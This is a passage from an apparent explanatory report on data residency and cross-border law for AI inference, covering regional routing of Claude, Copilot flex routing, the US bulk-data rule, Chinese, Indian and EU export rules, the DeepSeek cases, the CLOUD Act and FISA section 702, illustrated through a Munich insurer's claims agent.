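To run Claude in Europe, then, the insurer has to buy it through a cloud company. AWS's Bedrock service offers EU routing for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The insurer cannot restrict a recent Claude model to Germany, because AWS offers none in Frankfurt alone. AWS does run the slightly older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Stockholm alone or Ireland alone.

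Google Cloud also offers Claude in Europe, and the region depends on the address to which the customer sends its requests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* marked Europe as "coming soon" for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers. But an answer further down the same page already recommended Foundry to European customers, so a buyer should get written confirmation of the region.

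The table sets out the terms as they stood between August and November 2026.

| Service | Where a European customer can keep inference | Price and conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | EEA and Switzerland | No extra charge | CPU work, outside tools, beta features |
| OpenAI's API | Europe | OpenAI's approval and a new project | Outside tools |
| Anthropic's API | Nowhere in Europe | 1.1 times the standard price for US-only | European inference and storage |
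| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | EU, or one EU Region for some models | No routing surcharge, but global routing is cheaper for some models | Fable and Mythos models |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Europe | Google's own regional prices | Some advanced features may differ |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Nowhere in Europe yet | 1.1 times the standard price for the US zone | European inference |
| Microsoft Copilot | EU and EFTA countries | In the contract for eligible customers | Peak periods, if flex routing is on |

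### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process the data of business and public-sector customers within the EU and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency* (Brill and Lorimer, 2025) describes three phases. Microsoft began with customer data in January 2023. A year later it added pseudonymised personal data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. It completed the Boundary in February 2025 by adding technical support records.

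The Boundary has always had exceptions. Microsoft may send essential data abroad when a security threat needs a coordinated global response. Some optional features also send data abroad. For example, Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data* lists an old tool for looking up meanings and translations. If an administrator turns it back on, the text users look up goes to the United States or Southeast Asia.

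In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced "end-to-end AI data-processing in Europe" as part of the Boundary. It also planned to let customers in 15 countries have their Copilot interactions processed in their own country, and scheduled eleven of those countries, including Germany, for 2026. According to heise online's *Microsoft* (2025), the German service would start at the end of 2026 and was intended for the public sector and highly regulated industries.

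### Flex routing

About five months later, Microsoft made a large exception to the Boundary. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces the notice to administrators that, from 17 April 2026, Copilot's inference could run outside the Boundary during peak demand. Microsoft names the United States, Canada and Australia as possible locations. Microsoft's *Change log* records that on 3 April the company added Copilot to the services that send some customer data out of the Boundary on an ongoing basis.

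Much more than the user's question can leave Europe. *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, points out that Copilot finds relevant emails and files and adds them to the prompt before inference begins. Microsoft stresses that the data remain encrypted in transit and at rest, and that stored data stay inside the Boundary apart from limited pseudonymised data, but neither assurance covers the inference itself.

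Flex routing also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, where even rare use could send many files out of Europe. Suppose the Munich agent ran there and flex routing sent a random 1% of its calls abroad. A claim takes 40 calls, so the chance that all of them stay in Europe is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Each call carries the whole claim file, so about a third of the medical reports would leave Europe at least once. In practice, the calls sent abroad would cluster at peak times, so fewer reports would leave, but each of those would be sent abroad in more of its calls.

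The default setting depends on the customer. Microsoft originally planned to turn on flex routing for existing customers on 17 April unless an administrator objected, and it set the same default for accounts created after 25 March. It later partly changed course. Itdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reported that customers would now have to opt in, as Microsoft had confirmed to the technology site Tweakers.

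schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* gives a narrower account of what Microsoft told Tweakers. On this account, the setting may be off by default for large companies, schools and public bodies, while other customers may still have it on. This fits better with Microsoft's own documentation, which still describes flex routing as on by default for eligible accounts created after 25 March. The difference confused administrators too. A reader of Office 365 for IT Pros with a Dutch account found a second notice, with the setting off, which the site's author in Ireland had not received.

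Administrators can turn flex routing off at any time, but Microsoft may take up to a week to apply the change. Copilot Studio has its own setting in a separate control panel, but turning flex routing off in the main Microsoft 365 panel also turns it off in Copilot Studio. Customers who have bought multi-geo, an option for spreading a company's data across several countries, do not get the setting.

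Microsoft's stated reason is to keep Copilot consistent at busy times. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* describes it more bluntly as a way to ease European capacity shortages. Office 365 for IT Pros questions whether demand for Copilot exceeds European capacity, since few customers use it. There could still be a shortage, because Microsoft may have reserved few European GPUs for Copilot.

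The GDPR allows transfers with safeguards, so Itdaily went too far when it wrote that Microsoft has to keep European customers' data in Europe to comply. Microsoft executive Lamanna (2026) describes the Boundary in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* as going beyond current regulatory requirements. The default is a better target for criticism, because a customer that relied on the Boundary to avoid transfers probably has no transfer assessment ready and may not learn that it needs one until its files have already been sent to Canada. Office 365 for IT Pros concludes that customers can no longer trust Microsoft's defaults and have to check every change the company announces.

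Microsoft's treatment of Claude in Copilot has changed just as quickly. In January 2026 Microsoft listed Anthropic's models as an exception to the EU Data Boundary and left them off by default in Europe. On 5 November, Lamanna announced that Microsoft would move their processing inside the Boundary by the end of the year, but still described them as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn them on in Europe on 9 December, except where an administrator had explicitly disabled them.

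Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 remain off unless an administrator opts in. Anthropic stores the data sent to these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover that stored data. A company could keep every Copilot document inside the Boundary and still lose that protection for anything it sends to these models, which are the strongest available.

### What the customer gives up

The most serious drawback of regional inference is the narrower choice of models. AWS offers Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from its EU Regions only through global routing, so an insurer that insists on inference in Europe has to use Opus 5.5 or another model. Opus 5.5 may well be good enough for ordinary accident claims. The insurer can find out by comparing it with one of the globally routed models on old claims with invented names and details, which avoids sending real files abroad.

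The gap can be much wider in a smaller region. In August 2026, customers with inference residency in the United Arab Emirates could use only one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in ChatGPT and the API. In ChatGPT, they also had no image generation or improved memory. OpenAI excludes beta features from residency in every region, so regional customers tend to get new features later.

Newer models may also be harder to confine to one country than the ones they replace. AWS lets customers run Opus 5 entirely within its Stockholm Region or entirely within its Ireland Region, but it has no single-Region option in the EU for the newer Opus 5.5. A customer whose contracts restrict processing to one country may have to stay on the old model or renegotiate.

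Price matters less, at least per claim. If a European region carried the same 10% premium that Anthropic charges for US-only inference, the insurer would pay for the equivalent of 1.74 million input tokens per claim instead of 1.58 million. The total premium grows with every claim, while a transfer impact assessment costs roughly the same for a hundred claims as for a million. Regional inference is therefore more likely to save money for a small insurer than for a large one.

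Capacity is harder to secure with in-Region routing, because requests count against that Region's quota and cannot move elsewhere if its machines are full or fail. EU-wide routing is a sensible compromise for most European companies, because requests can run in several countries, all under the GDPR. An agent should still be able to pause and retry, since one refused call can interrupt a long task.

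### How a customer can check the location

The location field in Anthropic's API responses can help catch a wrong setting, so the insurer should log it with every call. But the field is the provider's own statement, and a faulty router or a dishonest provider could report the wrong place.

Response time is only weak evidence of where a model ran. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and northern Virginia is roughly 7,000 kilometres from Munich, so a round trip between them takes at least 70 milliseconds. If a user in Munich gets a reply faster than that, the model did not run in Virginia. But large models usually take longer than 70 milliseconds to begin answering wherever they run, so response time can rarely rule Virginia out.

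The insurer has to rely mainly on its contract. Article 28 of the GDPR obliges processors to allow audits, and the contract can require routing records and prompt notice of any change. Some hardware can also provide partial technical proof through an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software it is running, but this alone does not show where the machine is.

### The Munich claim in a European region

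Suppose the insurer moves its agent to Claude Opus 5.5 on Bedrock with EU routing. Its software still assembles the prompt in Munich, and should also extract the text of the medical report there so that no outside service has to open the PDF. If AWS or another supplier hosts the store of policy terms and old claims, the insurer has to choose a European location for it separately.

The 40 calls may then run in several EU countries, for example one in Stockholm and the next in Milan. The GDPR applies in both places, but Sweden and Italy have different rules for when and how police may seize a machine. The model also generates its reasoning inside the EU.

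Tools are the largest remaining gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude outside services from their residency commitments. Moving the model to Europe does not change where the document service runs. The insurer should run web searches and document requests from its own software, taking the same precautions as it would with a model abroad.

The insurer needs to decide separately where to store logs and the agent's memory. It can keep its own audit records and the agent's memory in Munich. It should ask AWS where it stores any abuse-monitoring records and whether support staff outside the EEA can open them. Using Anthropic's Managed Agents service would undo much of the effort to keep data in the region, because the service stores the agent's memory in the United States.

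Some transfers will probably remain, mostly through tools, and the insurer still needs safeguards for those. But if transfers to the United States became unlawful, the agent would lose some of its searches and keep its model. It could continue settling claims, with an employee doing the searches it no longer could.

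## Barring certain data from certain countries

Some governments hold that certain data should not reach certain countries at all, whatever the sender and the recipient have agreed. A contract cannot bind the recipient's government, so better drafting doesn't help when the sender's country regards that government as the threat. On this view, neither the company that holds the data nor the people described in them should be able to waive the ban.

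### The case for a ban, and the free-trade objection

The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) argues that hostile governments can use large sets of personal data to blackmail officials, follow soldiers and intimidate dissidents, and that AI makes it easier to pick out useful targets. The document contains the final text of the rule, 28 CFR Part 202.

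The department refused to make an exception for people who consent to sharing their data. People who share a record consider only their own interests, but many such choices together endanger everyone, which the department calls a "negative externality". It compares the rule to export controls, under which a company can't decide for itself to sell sensitive technology to an adversary.

Licata (2026), who helped to run the programme at the Justice Department and wants Congress to fund it, provides some evidence in *Closing the Front Door*. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 US service members for 12 to 32 cents each. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed that it had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Removing names would not have solved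 the problem, because a person's movements between home and work are often enough to identify them.

This evidence is about data that brokers sell, and Licata gives no example of a government obtaining data from a model's prompts. An inference provider usually promises to use the data only to answer the customer. Still, a foreign intelligence service would learn more from a medical report in a prompt than from a broker's record, so the concern is reasonable even without a known case.

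Governments have different reasons for restricting where data goes. China restricts exports of "important data", which it defines as data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their data in India because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access".

Advocates of free trade object that such bans cut companies off from good suppliers, encourage other countries to retaliate, and rest on grounds that outsiders cannot check. One commenter told the Justice Department that its rule conflicted with the US commitment to trusted cross-border data flows. The department replied that the rule restricts only commercial transactions that pose unacceptable security risks and therefore "lack the trust required for the free flow of data".

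This reply is somewhat circular, since the same government decides whom to trust. A better defence is that the rule is narrow, because it names only six countries and a few kinds of data, and the executive order behind it rules out any general duty to store data in the United States. Broader restrictions can be hard to sustain. Geopolitechs' *China Presented a Gift* attributes China's relaxation of its export rules in 2024 partly to a weak economy and complaints from businesses.

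### The US rule on bulk data

The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. It limits the access to certain data that US persons, including American companies and anyone in the United States, may give to "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also limits access by "covered persons", who include foreign companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned from them, and foreigners who live there or work for such companies.

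For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold, counted over the preceding 12 months:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale protein data | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
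| Financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Linked personal identifiers | More than 100,000 US persons |

If a dataset combines several kinds, the lowest applicable threshold counts. Some data about government sites and personnel have no threshold at all.

Suppose a US hospital pays a Chinese company to run the model for its agent, and the agent reads the files of 1,000 new patients each month. The hospital passes the threshold for health data in the eleventh month, even though no prompt contains more than one file. Sending each file 40 times wouldn't make this happen sooner, because the threshold is based on the number of people, not tokens. Replacing names with codes wouldn't keep the hospital under the threshold either, because anonymised and encrypted data also count.

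The hospital's contract is a vendor agreement, a category that expressly includes cloud computing. Above the threshold, it is a "restricted transaction", which the hospital may enter only if it follows security requirements from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* requires the hospital to prevent covered persons from accessing data that are identifiable or can be linked to someone. National Law Review's *CISA Publishes Security Requirements* lists possible measures, including privacy-preserving computation and denying access. CISA treats a combination of measures as invalid if it fails to prevent access.

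Ordinary inference cannot meet this standard because the provider's machines have to read the report, and a few harmless fields would rarely be enough for an agent that judges medical notes. According to Mondaq's *CISA Security Requirements for Restricted Data Transactions Under New DOJ Rule*, the proposed requirements also mentioned homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting them. This would solve the problem in principle, but so far it has been far slower than ordinary computation. For most agents, restricted transactions with a Chinese provider are therefore forbidden in practice. The rule bans such transactions when they involve bulk genomic or other omic data, even if the parties meet the security requirements.

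The server's location matters less than who can access the data. In one of the department's examples, a Chinese-owned company that the government has designated as a covered person opens a data centre in the United States. American customers who store bulk data there are engaging in restricted transactions, even though the data never leave the country.

In another example, a US genetic-testing company stores its database with a foreign cloud provider that is not a covered person. The provider hires database managers who live in a country of concern. The rule doesn't forbid the storage contract, as long as the US company did not arrange the hiring or structure the deal to evade the rule. This is a considerable gap for inference, because people in China could access American prompts through a provider in a third country.

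Models can also leak their training data. The rule bars a US company from licensing a chatbot to covered persons if the company knows or should know that they could extract bulk health data from the chatbot. A hospital that trains its own model on patient files would therefore need to be careful about who can use it.

Some business is exempt from these restrictions. A US bank may use a data centre in China to process customers' payments in China, because this is an ordinary part of the service. The exemption doesn't cover using the same data centre for payments between people in the United States.

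Civil fines can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, and individuals risk up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force*. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) described the duties for restricted transactions as fully in force. But Licata wrote the same month that the programme had "largely remained inert" since the government published guidance in April 2025. The administration's 2027 budget request included no money for the programme, although the department had estimated that it needed only about $15 million a year. A company that ignores the rule may escape notice for now, but the government has ten years to bring a case.

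### China's rules on data leaving the country

China's general rules depend on the type and amount of data exported, and apply to exports to Germany as well as the United States. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes three routes for exporters: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification. The certification route began operating only recently, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026).

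Since March 2024, the route has depended on how many people's data a company has exported since 1 January of the current year:

- **No route needed:** ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people.
- **Standard contract or certification:** ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000.
- **Security assessment:** ordinary data on more than 1 million people, sensitive data on 10,000 or more, or any important data.

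Bird & Bird's *An In-Depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime* explains that operators of critical infrastructure in China generally need an assessment regardless of how many people's data they send abroad. Draft rules for small companies largely repeat the 2024 exemptions, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

If an agent in Shanghai calls a model in Frankfurt, it exports the data of every customer in the prompt. Health data are sensitive, so a single diagnosis can be enough to require a standard contract. The purpose matters too. An agent that sends a traveller's name abroad to book a hotel is exempt, because the traveller's contract requires the transfer. If the same agent sends the name to a foreign model to plan advertising, this exemption doesn't apply.

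Important data are harder to recognise in a prompt because they need not be about people. Companies may generally assume that their data are not important unless the authorities have notified them or published a description that covers the data. Ministries are now publishing these descriptions. Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines* describes car industry rules, in force since July 2026, that set out which activities count as exports and clarify which data are important.

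Some free-trade zones use a negative list, which names the data that still need one of the three routes and exempts the rest. Companies using Shanghai's list must still assess privacy risks and keep logs of outbound transfers, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List Update*. An agent's software would have to write these logs automatically.

### India's personal data and payment rules

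India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data, including data in ordinary AI prompts, to any country that the government has not restricted by notice. The government's rules, published in November 2025, gave companies 18 months to prepare for the transfer provisions. The rules also allow the government to set conditions on making data available to foreign states, and to require the most significant data handlers to keep specified data in India.

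An older, stricter rule covers payment data. In 2018, the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store full transaction data only in India, with a limited exception for the foreign part of an international payment. In 2021, it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because they had not complied. It lifted these bans over the following year or so.

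The Reserve Bank allows processing abroad if the company deletes the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever comes first. An agent that checks Indian payments for fraud could perhaps use a foreign model, but the abuse logs that providers usually keep for 30 days would violate those terms. Zero data retention would remove the logs, but the company would still need to check how long the provider's caches last.

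### Technical data and US export controls

Export controls also apply to prompts that contain no personal data. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technical data out of the country is an export, even if nobody abroad reads the data. If an American engineer asks an agent to check the design of a controlled component and the model runs in Ireland, the engineer's company has exported the design to Ireland. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. Much commercial technology can be sent to Ireland without a licence but may need one for China.

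The customer, not the cloud company, is normally responsible for an export. An engineering firm that leaves its model on global routing could therefore export a design to a country it never chose. Routing within the United States prevents this, but showing controlled data to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export, so the firm also has to ask who at the provider can read its prompts.

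The regulations contain an exception for encrypted data, which applies if all of these conditions hold:

1. The data are unclassified.
2. They stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt them.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
4. The sender does not intentionally store the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

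An engineering firm can use this exception to keep encrypted drawings on a server in Ireland. Ordinary inference there fails the second condition because the provider decrypts the prompt. Calling the provider the intended recipient would mean that the firm had deliberately given a foreign recipient a readable copy, which the exception was never meant to permit. Confidential computing, which is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data, might change the answer, depending on who controls the keys.

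### The DeepSeek cases

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025 and became the main test of how other countries treat inference run in China. The authorities that acted against DeepSeek relied on general privacy law, which doesn't single out China.

*EU Trends and Developments* (Bronsky, Brisov and colleagues, 2026) describes Italy's case against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and so was not subject to the GDPR. The authority rejected this argument because DeepSeek offered its service to Italian users. It found that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, as Article 27 requires, and that storing the data in China breached the security duties in Article 32. On 30 January, it ordered DeepSeek to stop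 processing Italian users' data. The order was definitive, so it has no end date, and Bronsky and colleagues report no decision to lift it.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app from their German stores. The commissioner considered the app's transfers of data to China unlawful under Article 46 of the GDPR, because DeepSeek had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. The commissioner made the request under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires app stores to examine such a notice but leaves the decision to them, so the request was not a ban.

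Berlin's legal ground is also open to challenge, because the EDPB sees no transfer when people type their own data into a foreign app. Berlin's argument is stronger for data that DeepSeek then passed to other companies in China. Italy's finding on security doesn't depend on whether a transfer took place.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent, which broke Korean rules on overseas transfers. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent there and to establish a proper legal basis for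 its transfers. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, and it resumed downloads on 28 April. Korea thus sought to correct DeepSeek's use of inference in China rather than stop the service, as Italy had done.

These cases concern DeepSeek's own service. A company that runs the downloadable model on its own machines sends nothing to China. If the Munich insurer used DeepSeek's service for claims, it would itself be exporting medical reports to China, which has no adequacy decision. It could sign standard clauses, but it would then have to show that Chinese authorities could not override them, which would be hard after Berlin's finding. The GDPR can therefore come close to banning the transfer of claim files to China, although it does not name the country.

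### One prompt with American and Chinese data

Suppose a US company sells heart monitors in the United States and China and wants to know whether the monitors in both countries share a fault. In each prompt, its agent compares a few American patients' health records with a few Chinese customers' repair records. Between January and December, the agent processes the records of 12,000 Americans and 30,000 Chinese customers.

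The American records exceed the US threshold of 10,000. The Chinese records are harder to classify. If they are ordinary customer data, 30,000 people is well below China's limit of 100,000, and the company needs none of the three routes. But a person who owns a heart monitor may well have a heart condition. If the Chinese authorities regard the records as health data, the company needs a security assessment.

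| Where the model runs | US bulk-data rule | Chinese export rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with a US provider | Allowed if no covered person has access | Exempt if the data are ordinary; assessment if sensitive |
| China, with a Chinese provider | In practice forbidden | No export |
| Singapore, with a provider that is not a covered person | Allowed, unless arranged to evade the rule | Same as for the United States |

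Using an American cloud company's region in China would not help, because Chinese companies operate these regions. Singapore has no advantage over the United States under either rule, and if the prompts include controlled design data, the company must also check whether it needs an export licence. Running the model in Frankfurt would make the GDPR apply as well, because a European provider that returns the results to the United States is itself making a transfer.

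The United States is therefore the simplest single location, but only if the Chinese data are exempt or the Chinese authorities approve the export. If approval is required and they refuse it, no single location complies with both countries' rules. The company also has to control who receives the model's answers. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary are usually covered persons, so the company cannot freely send them a report that quotes the American patients' records. The US rule exempts some routine dealings within a corporate group, such as payroll, but a fault investigation may not qualify.

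The company could instead split the work. One agent would read the Chinese records with a model in China and export only totals, such as the number of failures for each product model and year of manufacture. A second agent in the United States would compare these totals with the American records. Neither agent should have access to the other's notes or history. This arrangement would probably reveal a faulty batch, but it could miss a fault that shows up only when an agent compares individual patients' histories.

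## Looking to who can be ordered to hand data over

A US court can order the provider's American parent company to retrieve the Munich insurer's claim files from Frankfurt. On the fourth view, what matters is therefore which countries can give binding orders to a company that controls the data. The concern is compelled access, in which a provider must disclose data under a court order, warrant or intelligence directive.

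Prosecutors and worried customers both hold this view. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it a "long-established U.S. and international principle" that a company under a country's jurisdiction can be made to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Without this rule, a suspect could put evidence out of reach by choosing a foreign server. Customers such as a European insurer worry because the same rule means that a local server gives them less protection than it seems to.

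*Legal Access to the Global Cloud* proposes that US law apply the same rules to requests for data stored abroad wherever the cloud company has its headquarters, because unequal rules would give some companies a competitive advantage and split up the internet. It also argues that the United States can no longer set the rules alone and needs agreements that give other countries similar access.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

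In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because it chose the data centre based on the country users gave when they signed up. It handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails.

The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so the disclosure would happen there. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland, and that the government should ask the Irish authorities for help under the two countries' treaty. The trial court agreed with the government, but in 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft, because nothing in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 showed that Congress meant warrants under the Act to apply abroad.

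The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. In March, Congress settled the question in the government's favour by amending the 1986 law through the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (the CLOUD Act), as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The key provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to preserve or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The duty applies to companies that let people send communications and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. Running a model for paying customers over the internet looks like computer processing. OpenAI and Anthropic both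 cite the same chapter of US law when they explain how they preserve data for investigators, which suggests they accept that it applies to them.

*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control". The phrase also appears in the rules for US civil lawsuits, where courts disagree about what it means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to get the data, and others ask whether it can get the data in practice. An American parent company that can log in to its subsidiary's machines in Frankfurt would probably have control under either test. If only the subsidiary's staff can log in, the parent may still have control because it can replace the subsidiary's directors. The argument that the parent has control is weakest when it can neither log in nor demand access.

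Foreign companies can also be subject to the CLOUD Act. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* stresses that the law can reach any provider with "minimum" contacts with the US economy, perhaps including a foreign company that only offers its services there online. Microsoft benefits from this point because it weakens the case for buying from its European rivals, but US courts do generally decide jurisdiction over companies this way. A German model provider with no American customers is much safer from a US warrant than one with an office in New York.

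The Act does not let US investigators collect data in bulk. To get the content of communications, they need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the content includes evidence of a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic count prompts and responses as content in their reports on government requests. A subpoena, which requires much less evidence, can be enough for names, payment details and similar records.

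A provider can ask the court to change or cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703* sets out the statutory procedure. The provider has 14 days to file a motion. The court weighs US and foreign interests, the penalties the provider might face, where the customer and provider are, how important the information is, and whether investigators could get it by less harmful means. While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but normally doesn't have to hand it over.

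A provider can use the procedure only if the foreign law is that of a country with a qualifying agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU does not, although the European Commission began negotiations in 2019. A provider that receives a warrant for German data can therefore rely only on comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws where they can. Comity gives the judge more freedom to reject the provider's objection. In a 1987 case about French documents, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it.

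The agreements also allow foreign investigators to send orders straight to American companies. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 such orders for content from Britain in the first half of 2025. Without an agreement, US law generally requires foreign police to go through the Justice Department and an American court. Neither side may use an agreement to target the other's residents, but an EU agreement would not stop US prosecutors from using ordinary warrants. For the Munich insurer, the main benefit of an EU agreement would be a better-defined right for the provider to object.

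### Section 702 and the status of AI companies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) worries European courts more than the CLOUD Act does. Section 702 is for gathering intelligence rather than investigating crimes, and the government needs no evidence of a crime to use it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the government's general procedures for a year at a time. The government can then direct companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States without asking the court about each person.

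| | CLOUD Act warrant | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating a crime | Foreign intelligence |
| Who can be a target | Anyone, if there is evidence | Non-Americans believed to be abroad |
| Judge's role | Approves each warrant | Approves yearly procedures |
| Time covered | Usually existing data | Can include future communications |
| Notice to the customer | Allowed unless a court forbids it | Forbidden |

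Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has not stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives remain valid until they expire. Companies can still challenge a directive before the surveillance court, which can still punish those that ignore its orders. According to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, the court approved the current procedures on 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027.

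The government wants Congress to restore the law before then. In November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would be more likely to reform the law, took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were among those pushing for a quick renewal. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

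The debate in Washington is mostly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that such a rule would not help non-citizens outside the United States. The Munich claimant would gain more if the law lapsed, because after March 2027 the government would generally have to show the court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

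Section 702's definition of a provider almost certainly covers AI companies, although no published court decision confirms this. It includes the Stored Communications Act's category of computer storage or processing services for the public, which fits paid inference. In 2024, Congress also added most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That would cover many data-centre operators, so the owner of the building in Frankfurt could be ordered to hand over data, as could the model provider. One of the bills now before Congress would narrow the definition.

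The companies' own figures do not show whether the government has used section 702 against them. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists between 0 and 249 national security requests for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. US law lets companies publish only ranges like these, so either company may have received none.

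It is also unclear how an agency would use section 702 against an inference provider. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They select targets by identifiers that the targets use, such as email addresses. The Munich claimant has no account with the model provider, because the insurer's software is the only party to the exchange that does. Her medical report would be at risk mainly if the insurer or one of its employees were a target. A person of interest who chats directly with a model is much easier to target.

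### Europe's limits on foreign orders

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or an authority's decision ordering the handover of personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, US prosecutors ask the German authorities for help, and a German court can check the request before anyone hands over the file. This protects the claimant better than an American judge's review alone, but it can take months.

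Article 48 allows some disclosures without a treaty, because it leaves the other grounds for transfer in Chapter V open. Under the EDPB's guidance, a provider that wants to comply with a foreign order needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a valid ground for the transfer. An American warrant cannot supply the legal basis, because only EU or member-state law can create a legal obligation that the GDPR recognises. The exceptions in Article 49 might supply the transfer ground in rare cases, such as when someone's life is in danger. In a routine investigation, both will usually be hard to find. The fine for an unlawful transfer can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

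The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, extends similar protection to data that are not about people. In the insurer's case, this would include the agent's source code and its rules for valuing damaged cars. Article 32 requires cloud and similar services to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures against foreign government access that would break EU or national law. Without a treaty, the provider may disclose such data only if the foreign legal system meets these conditions:

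- The order gives reasons, is proportionate, and is specific, for example by naming suspects or offences.
- A court in the foreign country can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of the interests that EU law protects.

Many US criminal warrants could probably meet these conditions. A section 702 directive would be less likely to meet them, because no judge approves the individual target. The provider must also disclose as little as the order permits, and tell the customer beforehand unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

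Article 28 of the Data Act requires providers to state on their websites which jurisdiction their infrastructure is subject to, and to describe their measures against unlawful foreign access. These duties probably apply to inference services, because the Act's definition covers scalable computing that customers use on demand. Under this wording, however, a provider might name only Germany for its machines in Frankfurt, without mentioning that its parent company is subject to orders from courts in New York.

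### Europe's own orders across borders

European governments use the same reasoning as the US government when they need evidence. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judge in one member state to order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate directive requires foreign companies that offer covered services in the EU to appoint someone there to receive the orders, and penalties can reach 2% of worldwide turnover.

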